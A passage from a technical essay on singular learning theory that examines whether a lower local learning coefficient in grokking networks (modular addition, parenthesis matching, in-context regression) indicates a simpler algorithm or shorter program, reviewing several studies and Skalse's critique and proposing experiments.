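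Soft directions, along which the loss curves only slightly, are a likely cause. A ReLU neuron produces a ramp with one kink, so high-frequency waves require large output weights that nearly cancel. To add a wave of frequency k, a wide network needs output weights proportional to k². The curvature in that direction is therefore proportional to 1/k⁴, so a tenfold increase in frequency lowers it 10,000-fold. In the linear model, every wave has the same curvature if the inputs are evenly spread. When the loss is half the average squared error, that curvature is ½, and each coefficient adds 0.49 to λ̂ at nβ = 80 and γ = 1.

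The footnote is a counterexample to the claim that memorizing models always have higher estimates than generalizing ones, but it is not evidence about two solutions within one network. To compare two such solutions, one could train the same ReLU network once on the sine values and once on the same values in shuffled order.

Comparing λ across architectures has a use in Bayesian statistics, where the model with the lower λ has the smaller complexity penalty at equal loss. But this penalty depends on the architecture as well as on the function the model has learned.

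### When the general solution comes first

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that move from a general solution to a specialized one. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. For each sequence, the experimenters pick one set of eight weights, called a task, from a fixed list of M tasks and use it for the whole sequence. The network must predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

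One solution is ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the earlier pairs and works for any task of this kind. The specialized solution averages the M listed tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs. It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does worse than ridge regression on new tasks, and the network must store the list in some form.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, without weight decay. With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended close to the specialized solution, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. It was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128.

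They explain this with the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free energy. They assume that something similar happens as training continues, with training steps in place of examples:

| Number of tasks | Specialized solution compared with ridge regression | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | much lower loss, lower LLC | straight to the specialized solution |
| Intermediate | lower loss, higher LLC | ridge regression first, then the specialized solution |
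| Large | slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | ridge regression throughout |

The estimates broadly agreed with these expectations. Among networks that ended with the specialized solution, λ̂ increased with M. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the same number of tasks at which networks began to approach ridge regression before approaching the specialized solution. Above 32 tasks, λ̂ unexpectedly stopped rising, possibly because the networks only approximated the specialized solution.

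Memorizing solutions therefore don't always have a higher λ̂, even within one architecture. When there were few tasks to store, the specialized solution had the lower estimate. The two curves from the 2023 hackathon suggest the same for very small addition tables, but only when extrapolated.

The estimate for ridge regression came from a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks, so the two solutions were not compared on the same data. The sampler also had not fully converged for the final networks trained on few tasks, so those estimates may be too low, which would exaggerate the advantage of the specialized solution at small M. With nβ = 30 and a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the 4,000 steps per chain were enough to explore only directions with curvature above roughly 0.2.

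Carroll and colleagues also estimated λ̂ during training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, λ̂ spiked at about the time the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if the network was leaving ridge regression for a more complex solution. For larger values, the spike was weak or absent, and the change of solution overlapped with a late fall in λ̂ that occurred at every M.

Grokking goes the other way, from memorizing to generalizing. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off doesn't cover transitions that reduce complexity, but that lower-order terms in the free energy could account for them. Suppose two basins have equal loss and their coefficients differ by 100, but the bounded terms favour the more complex basin by 500 nats. Ignoring the other terms, a Bayesian learner would prefer the more complex basin until log n reached 5, at about 148 examples. Explaining grokking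 this way would again require replacing the number of examples with training time.

The analogy also fails for large M. With any finite number of tasks, a Bayesian learner would eventually switch from ridge regression to the specialized solution, which always has a lower loss, but the networks above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that limited capacity, too little training or a loss of the ability to change may explain this, but they don't settle on one.

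### Choosing between two rules

In the next task, both solutions are rules rather than lookup tables. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. They left out of the training set strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, such as "))((". A network can therefore classify every training string correctly by checking that the parentheses nest properly or just by comparing the number of each kind. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them.

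Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, most of which clustered around one of the two rules, counting or nesting. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers, but nesting more common in networks with two. If weight decay favours the simpler solution, which rule is simpler depends on the number of layers.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to control which rule networks learn by changing the λ̂ of each solution. In 30 of the existing networks, they first measured how λ̂ would respond to giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings. They then compared the three networks that most consistently rejected the omitted strings with the three that did so least consistently. The strings that mainly raised λ̂ for nesting, which they call "almost nested", were typically valid strings followed by two extra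 closing parentheses. To raise λ̂ for counting, they chose "almost equal" strings, whose numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding more of them doesn't reveal the intended rule.

They then generated many more strings of each kind, built two modified training sets and trained 100 new networks on each set. The changes in λ̂ come from 15 of the original networks:

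| Training set | λ̂ of nesting networks | λ̂ of counting networks | Mean share of omitted strings rejected by new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | fell substantially | fell less | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second was meant to raise λ̂ for counting. It instead lowered λ̂ for both rules, but more for nesting, so the gap between them still moved in the intended direction. More networks also learned nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for changes this large. For example, almost nested strings make up about 0.5 percent of randomly generated strings but over a third of the rejected strings in the modified set.

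This is better evidence than a correlation within one training run that λ̂ is related to which solution a network learns, because Wang and Murfet changed the data and predicted the outcome. But the new strings may also have affected learning in other ways. An almost nested string is easy to reject by counting, so adding thousands of them could teach the network to count sooner, regardless of their effect on λ̂. A useful control would be a training set that makes counting equally easy to learn without changing the gap in λ̂.

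The true λ may not have changed much. If a network fits every string exactly, changing only how often each string occurs leaves λ the same, because the old and new losses differ by at most a constant factor near the solution. The modified sets also contained some new strings, which could raise λ, and an exact fit is impossible with cross-entropy. Still, much of the shift in λ̂ could come from curvature. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500. If giving a string ten times as much weight raises the curvature along one direction from 0.1 to 1, that direction's contribution to λ̂ rises from 0.01 to 0.08.

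The mixture of rules on the original data is also hard to explain by λ alone. With 200,000 training strings and equal losses, a difference of 1 in λ would make one rule 200,000 times as probable as the other. If about three in ten networks learn nesting, the difference in λ would have to be only about 0.07. Either the bounded terms cancel most of a larger difference, or gradient descent doesn't reach solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

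### Other transitions

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) compares λ̂ before and after a transition on two tasks, which it calls "Nanda" and "Barak" after earlier studies. The Barak task is presumably sparse parity, the kind of binary-digit task on which Pearce and colleagues also saw delayed generalization. The two estimates differed clearly on the Barak task (p < 0.001) but only marginally on the Nanda task (p ≈ 0.05). Sampling for about nine times as long gave similar ratios between them. These p-values are evidence that λ̂ changed, but don't establish that it fell.

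In the list-sorting networks of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, λ̂ fell without grokking, since there was no gap between training and validation loss. The networks sorted ten numbers between 0 and 50 and had one layer with two attention heads, the parts that select which earlier numbers to use. The heads first handled overlapping ranges of numbers but later divided the range between them, and λ̂ fell, even without weight decay.

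When the training lists contained more closely spaced numbers, λ̂ fell further but the loss on lists with ordinary spacing increased, so a lower λ̂ didn't mean broader generalization. This can happen because the only inputs that affect λ are those used to compute the loss, so a network can lower λ by specializing in the training distribution.

### What has to stay fixed

Comparing the λ of two solutions is therefore meaningful only if the architecture, loss and data are the same for both. Estimates of λ must also use the same sampler settings. Even then, the rule-based solution does not necessarily have the lower λ. If there is little to memorize, storing the answers may constrain the weights less than implementing the rule.

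Changing the architecture can reverse which of two solutions has the lower learning coefficient, even though each solution still computes the same function as before and so that function's program length is unchanged.

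## Whether a lower coefficient means a simpler algorithm

Some researchers read a fall in the LLC during grokking as a sign that the network has found a simpler algorithm. In modular addition, the Fourier solution appears to have a lower coefficient than a lookup table. A short program can also perform modular addition, whereas an arbitrary table needs a program about as long as its list of answers. By this reasoning, a low LLC would indicate a short program.

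Both observations show only that the two solutions fall in the same order whether ranked by LLC or by program length. Concluding that a lower LLC means a simpler algorithm would require a theorem that connects the two quantities, or a range of cases in which they rise and fall together.

### A model that assumes the link

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) explicitly conclude that a lower coefficient means a simpler algorithm. To get exact values, they replace the neural network with a p × p matrix of weights, one for each pair of frequencies, the first from input *a* and the second from input *b*. A memorizing solution uses all p² entries, while addition needs only the p entries on the diagonal, where the two frequencies match. They use half the number of nonzero entries as a stand-in for λ, so it falls from p²/2 to p/2, or from about 4,705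 to 48.5 at p = 97.

They then count the bits needed to list the nonzero entries, using 2 log₂ p bits for each entry's position and a fixed number of bits for its value. Program length and λ are both multiples of the number of nonzero entries, so they are proportional by definition. But a list is rarely the shortest program for a diagonal matrix. If the diagonal entries follow a simple rule, a loop can generate all of them, and the program hardly grows with p.

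The model's free energy formula also contradicts Zhang and colleagues' explanation, in which the complexity penalty dominates as the number of examples, n, grows. The generalizing solution has a small extra loss per example, and the memorizing solution has a larger complexity penalty. The formula multiplies the extra loss by n but the penalty only by log n, so more data would favour memorizing unless the extra loss disappeared. Zhang and colleagues present the model as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that its values are the LLCs of trained networks.

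Zhang and colleagues' measurements on trained transformers don't depend on this model. They sorted the weights of each layer into four equal-sized groups by value, cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and scored each block by how often small random programs produce it. The total complexity fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network generalized. Shrinking all the weights uniformly couldn't have caused this, because it leaves the groups unchanged. However, the score reflects local patterns in the stored weights, and they did not estimate the LLC of the same networks.

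### A theorem about description length

The best support for the inference comes from Urdshals and colleagues, who connect λ to description length. They prove that a two-part code exists whose redundancy on n examples is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. These are the same terms as in the free energy of a basin, without the loss.

Volumes in weight space determine the lengths in this code. Sender and receiver first agree on an architecture and on a finite list of distributions it can produce, dense enough that every other one lies within a tolerance ε of some entry. The code for an entry has length

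log (volume of all weights / volume of weights that produce the entry to within ε).

The sender transmits the entry closest to the best fit and then the data encoded with it. A smaller ε shortens the encoded data but lengthens the code for the entry. Setting ε proportional to 1/n balances the two lengths, and the volume law then gives λ log n for the entry's code.

A distribution thus has a short code when many weights produce it. The code's length puts an upper limit on program length, since a program can consist of a description of the architecture followed by the code. A low λ therefore means that the shortest program can't be very long, apart from the bounded terms, but a high λ doesn't rule out a short program of a completely different kind.

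Modular addition fits the theorem's conditions poorly. The architecture must be able to produce the true distribution exactly, and every outcome must have a probability above some fixed positive minimum, but in exact addition all wrong answers have probability zero. The examples must also be independent draws, with n growing while the model stays the same. A table has only p² cells, so a very large n would mean drawing the same cells repeatedly. The theorem's λ is also a property of the data distribution, so it doesn't distinguish between two sets of weights that fit the same data.

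Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument for a particular set of weights. Suppose a computer stores each of d weights on a grid with spacing h. If a grid cell has at most the volume of the region where the loss rises by less than ε, storage takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, or λ log₂(1/ε) in total. But a cell with the right volume may not fit inside the region. For the loss w₁² at ε = 10⁻⁴, the low-loss strip has area 0.04. A square cell with that area is 0.2 wide, but the strip is only 0.02 wide, so ordinary rounding could easily move w₁ out of the strip. A code has to adapt to the shape of the region to save as many bits as λ suggests.

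Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest grid that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. The number of grid intervals rose almost linearly with λ̂ over a selected range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that λ̂ is related to how much precision a network needs, although both quantities also increase with training time. The results match the formula less closely, because it makes the logarithm of the number of intervals proportional to λ. The formula also gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model, whose λ̂ was in the hundreds. The researchers say a main limitation is that the estimated coefficients likely differ from the true ones.

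### The bits at p = 23

The fits from the 2023 hackathon, 8p for addition and 0.8p² for random tables, make it possible to put numbers into the theorem's leading term. At p = 23 there are 423 training pairs. Assuming that λ̂ is in the usual convention:

| Message | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier network | 184 × log₂ 423 | about 1,600 |
| Memorizing network | 423 × log₂ 423 | about 3,700 |
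| Plain list of the labels | 423 × log₂ 23 | about 1,900 |

If the receiver knows the inputs and the rule, the labels can be sent in zero bits, so the redundancy is the full length of the message. By this count, describing the memorizing network takes almost twice as many bits as listing the labels it has memorized. Describing the Fourier network takes only about 300 fewer bits than listing the labels.

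If λ̂ is in the hackathon's own convention, λ is half as large and the networks take about 800 and 1,850 bits. The memorizing network then takes almost exactly as many bits as the list, but this match would occur at any p, so it isn't a confirmation. With one effective dimension per pair, each pair contributes ½ log₂ n bits, which is close to log₂ p whenever n is a large fixed share of p².

These figures aren't real message lengths, because they leave out the bounded terms. For an ordinary direction with curvature h, the sender has to state one weight to a precision proportional to 1/√(nh). Up to a fixed constant, the cost in bits is

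½ log₂ n + ½ log₂ h + log₂ (range of the weight).

Only the first term appears in λ log n. It is 4.4 bits at n = 423. The other two terms can easily be as large, and they also add up over the memorizing network's roughly 846 directions. The curvature would have to be about 18 times lower for the network's message to be as short as the plain list.

A difference of that size is realistic, since a direction that adjusts an input number affects about 37 times as much of the data as one that adjusts a single table entry. If the memorizing network's curvatures were lower by this factor and nothing else changed, its message would shrink by 2.6 bits per direction, to about 1,500 bits, which is shorter than the Fourier network's message. So at this table size, the omitted terms could change which network has the shorter message.

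In the theorem, such terms become negligible as n grows because the number of directions stays fixed. Here n can grow only if p does, which also adds directions. The terms that are constant in the theorem then grow like p² for a memorizing network, and the log n term outgrows them only slowly.

### How each quantity grows

The LLC scales like program length for random tables but not for modular addition. A program for addition modulo p needs a constant number of bits plus about log₂ p to state p, so going from p = 23 to p = 53 adds 1.2 bits. Over the same range, λ̂ log₂ n for the Fourier networks rises from about 1,600 bits to about 4,700, if they train on 80 percent of the table in both cases. For random tables, the list of answers and λ̂ log n both grow like p² log p.

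Much of this is explained by the input encoding, which doesn't indicate the order of the numbers. Renaming the numbers at random only reorders the network's weights, so λ stays exactly the same. But a program for the renamed table must also contain the list of new names, which lengthens it by up to log₂(p!) bits, or about 74 bits at p = 23 and 231 bits at p = 53.

The length of this list grows 3.1-fold between the two values of p, and λ̂ log n grows 2.9-fold, as one would expect of a description that treats the names as arbitrary. This makes sense because a network with such inputs has to learn where each number belongs on the circle even when the names are in their usual order.

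With a different encoding, λ no longer grows with p. Suppose a network receives the cosine and sine of 2πa/p and 2πb/p and has to return the cosine and sine of their sum. It must compute four products, and each takes two neurons that square their input, since xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². Eight neurons are therefore enough. Each has four input weights and two output weights, which makes 48 weights in total, so λ is at most half that, or 24, for every p. Yet the table of answers and the shortest program for it are unchanged.

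The memorized tables are a counterexample in the other direction. Experimenters usually create random tables with a software generator that starts from a short seed. The program for such a table consists of the generator, the seed and the table size, so its length also grows only like log p. If the hackathon tables were generated this way, both measured curves belong to tasks with short programs. Their growth rates, p and p², reflect what the networks had to store, because a network trained by gradient descent has practically no chance of finding the generator.

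The same problem arises when the network is made wider. Cullen and colleagues found that λ̂ grew in proportion to the number of neurons, but the shortest program for addition doesn't depend on the network. Even a program that prints the network's weights could stay short as the width grows. For Gromov's construction, that program would need the formula, the values of p and K, and a seed for the phases, so doubling the width would add about one bit.

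Circuit size, the number of components needed when each operation requires its own hardware, might better match the growth with p. A program can reuse the same instruction for every value of a, but a network that runs once from input to output has no loops. When each number has its own input position, any circuit for addition needs at least on the order of p components to read its inputs. However, circuit size would not explain the growth with width, because the smallest circuit does not depend on the network's size.

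### Other measures that agree

Two solutions can be ordered in only two ways, so many different measures will rank them the same way. Even an unrelated measure would give the expected order half the time. The Fourier solution's lower λ̂ could reflect a shorter program, but it could also reflect fewer constrained weights, a smaller weight norm, or greater compressibility.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured compressibility directly. They trained small transformers on four operations modulo 113, using 20 percent of the table for addition and multiplication and 30 percent for subtraction and division. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest compressed version of the weights that changed the loss by less than a chosen amount, usually 1. They replaced weight matrices with lower-rank ones, rounded the numbers and compressed the result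 with bzip2, a standard file compressor. An automated search chose how much to simplify.

The compressed size rose as the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. In networks trained without regularization, which never generalized, it rose and stayed high, so longer training alone doesn't explain the fall. The pattern was the same at several loss tolerances.

However, the regularized networks in the main result were trained with weight decay, noise and a penalty on the effective rank of their weight matrices. This penalty directly encourages low rank, which the compression procedure exploits. The results also depend on the compression method. Plain bzip2 on the original weights gave a nearly flat curve. Rounding without the low-rank step gave sizes about twice as large, and it did not show the fall for addition and subtraction in networks that used only weight decay.

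DeMoss and colleagues interpret compressed size as an upper bound on program length, since the compressed file and its decompressor together form a program. The bound falls in their curves. They also used it to calculate a theoretical limit on test error, but no compressed network was small enough to make that limit informative. The bound therefore remained far above the length of the few lines of code that addition requires.

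Their analysis of memorization is more helpful for interpreting λ̂. Once the receiver has a lookup table, sending the labels takes no further bits, but describing the table takes as many bits as the labels did, so memorizing compresses nothing. A rule saves bits only because the same description covers many examples. This argument concerns the total description length, so it applies even when no one knows the shortest program.

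A small weight norm doesn't guarantee a short description of the network. If a weight can take values up to r and the network depends on differences of size δ, the weight can hold about log(r/δ) units of information. Weight decay reduces r, but the network can still store as much information by using finer differences. For example, a weight between 0 and 1 that must be accurate to 0.001 holds as much information as one between 0 and 1,000 that must be accurate to 1.

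*Grokking as Compression* (2023) reports another measure, based on how nonlinear the network's computation is. It fell steadily between memorization and generalization on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on the binary operation XOR. On XOR it also rose briefly after the network generalized. Several measures thus decline during the same transition, and their agreement is no reason to think that λ̂ measures program length in particular.

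### Programs and networks as Bayesian learners

The case for a deeper connection starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that considers all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* sketches the idea that training a network roughly approximates this procedure. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, makes part of the idea precise for Bayesian learning. For any chosen weights w*, the total prediction error over N examples, measured in bits, is at most

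C + Nε + the total error of w*.

Here C is −log₂ of the share of weight space in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε of those at w* on every possible input. The corresponding bound for Solomonoff induction has program length in place of C and no Nε term, so a solution's rarity in weight space limits error in the same way that program length does.

C is related to λ but measures a different volume. λ depends on the average loss on the training pairs, while C requires close agreement on every input in the table. A change to a memorizing network that affects only its held-out answers does not change the training loss but can matter for C. Two solutions may therefore rank differently by λ than by C. Bushnaq leaves open whether C follows a similar scaling law as ε shrinks and whether SGLD could estimate it.

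The bound doesn't establish that rare solutions need long programs, so Bushnaq considers two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs can predict about as well as one using networks, with some overhead for describing the architecture. This is plausible because a program can simulate a network. The second is the converse, that a network can imitate a program with a fixed overhead. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because the argument's definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials.

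The second conjecture is more likely to hold for networks that can run arbitrary programs, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps. If the weights store a program, a shorter program leaves more of them unused and so gives a lower coefficient. Bushnaq has not found a proof even for these networks, partly because unused weights can interfere with the computation. The networks in the grokking studies produce their answer in a single pass and can't run arbitrary programs, so this argument linking program length to λ doesn't apply to them.

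Another approach is to design a training objective that is provably connected to algorithmic simplicity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) define description-length objectives whose minimum gives optimal compression, up to an additive constant, as the model's resources increase. They prove that such objectives exist for transformers. The guarantee comes from the design of the objective, so it doesn't apply to the LLC of a network trained in the usual way.

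Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, proposes more broadly that training is a search for programs, in a form efficient enough to be practical. Furman describes this as a hypothesis that many researchers share and that still needs a formal statement. A reader commenting on the post objected to the phrase "short programs", because all networks of a given architecture have the same number of weights at the same precision and so are programs of the same length. Generalization depends on whether the learned function is simple. A complete lookup table and a Fourier circuit generalize equally well if they compute the same function.

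Furman replied that there is a level between weights and functions, the "effective program". Inactive neurons and redundant weights can make the effective program much simpler than the full network. Two networks with the same function can also respond differently to training, because gradient descent depends on the weights it starts from, not on the shortest program that exists. Furman agreed that generalization ultimately depends on the function, and that it also requires real tasks to have simple solutions.

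This distinction makes the inference from the LLC more reasonable, because the LLC depends on the implementation, as an effective program should. But it also makes the inference weaker, because no one has yet defined an effective program precisely. Furman suggests that singular learning theory could help do so. If the LLC becomes part of that definition, a low LLC will mean a simple effective program by definition, and measuring it will provide no independent evidence of simplicity.

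### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that the theory does not tie a low learning coefficient to a simple function, because the connection depends on how the model maps weights to functions. Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree up to four. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is the product of two others, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. According to Skalse, when the only data point is (1, 1), a more complicated polynomial has a lower learning coefficient than a simpler one.

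This example doesn't work. Changing the constant term always changes the output by the same amount, so on a single data point the rank is 1 at every exact fit, and the half-rank rule gives λ = ½ for all of them. With five or more different inputs, each of the polynomial's five coefficients contributes ½ whatever its value, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. In a reply to the post, Murfet was also unsure which function had the lower learning coefficient.

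The general objection is correct, though, and a model with one weight b is enough to show it:

f(x) = b + (1 − b)(1 − b³)x⁴.

At b = 1 this is the constant function 1, and at b = 0 it is x⁴. Both fit the data point (1, 1). The error at that point is −b³(1 − b), so the squared loss is smooth and behaves like (1 − b)² near b = 1 and like b⁶ near b = 0. The constant function therefore has λ = 1/2 and x⁴ has λ = 1/6, so the more complicated function has the lower coefficient.

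Murfet accepted that such models exist but disputed that they count against the theory. Program length measures the information needed to specify a function from scratch, while the LLC measures the information needed to make nearly correct weights more accurate within a given model. Murfet thinks the two are related but not the same, and that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Skalse agreed that this gap was the point of the criticism.

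Other replies argued that program length is the wrong target, because if networks prefer functions with a low LLC over functions with short programs, the LLC is more useful for predicting what they learn. Skalse answered that this preference explains good generalization only if functions with a low LLC also tend to occur in real problems, which is a further assumption about the architecture and the world.

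One reply noted that program length also depends on the programming language. But switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, and there is no such limit on how much the LLC can change between models. With one of the two encodings of addition described above, the LLC stays at or below 24, and with the other it appears to grow in proportion to p.

Skalse also conceded that for neural networks, as opposed to models in general, a low coefficient almost certainly correlates with simplicity. A reply gave one reason to expect this. If a four-neuron network is fitted to data generated by a three-neuron network, the spare neuron creates extra directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the output. Data from a smaller network therefore allow more degeneracy. This supports a connection between λ and the size of the smallest network that fits the data, a measure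 closer to circuit size than to program length.

### Experiments that could tell the measures apart

A useful experiment would change one measure of simplicity while keeping another fixed. It could start by comparing the clock and pizza algorithms, which give the same answers and so share a shortest program. The pizza networks had constant attention, so the architectures would have to be matched first, perhaps by copying a pizza network's weights into a transformer with trainable attention and setting the weights that control attention to zero, which makes attention uniform. If both networks fit the training pairs equally well but had clearly different coefficients, λ would depend on the implementation. Equal coefficients would be less informative, because two different algorithms could constrain the weights equally by chance.

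A sharper test would compare random tables made from physical noise with ones made by a generator with a short seed. For large tables, their program lengths would differ by thousands of bits. If λ̂ were the same for both, it couldn't be measuring program length.

Changing the description length in small steps would provide more than a ranking of two solutions. For example, one could start with the addition table for p = 23 and replace r answers with random wrong ones. When r is small, each exception adds about 13.5 bits to the program, 9 for its position and 4.5 for the new answer. If λ̂ rose in proportion to r, it would track how much information the network has to store, although other measures such as the norm might rise too. Holding the norm fixed during training, as Truong and colleagues did, would help separate λ̂ from the norm.

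Running the LLC estimator and the compression procedure of DeMoss and colleagues on the same checkpoints, for networks of different widths, could also directly test the connection with description length. If λ̂ and the compressed size both doubled when the number of neurons doubled, the result would support interpreting λ̂ as a description length relative to the architecture. If λ̂ doubled but the compressed size stayed the same, the extra λ̂ would come from redundancy that a better code could remove, or from the sampler's settings. Repeating the estimates at several values of nβ would distinguish these two explanations.
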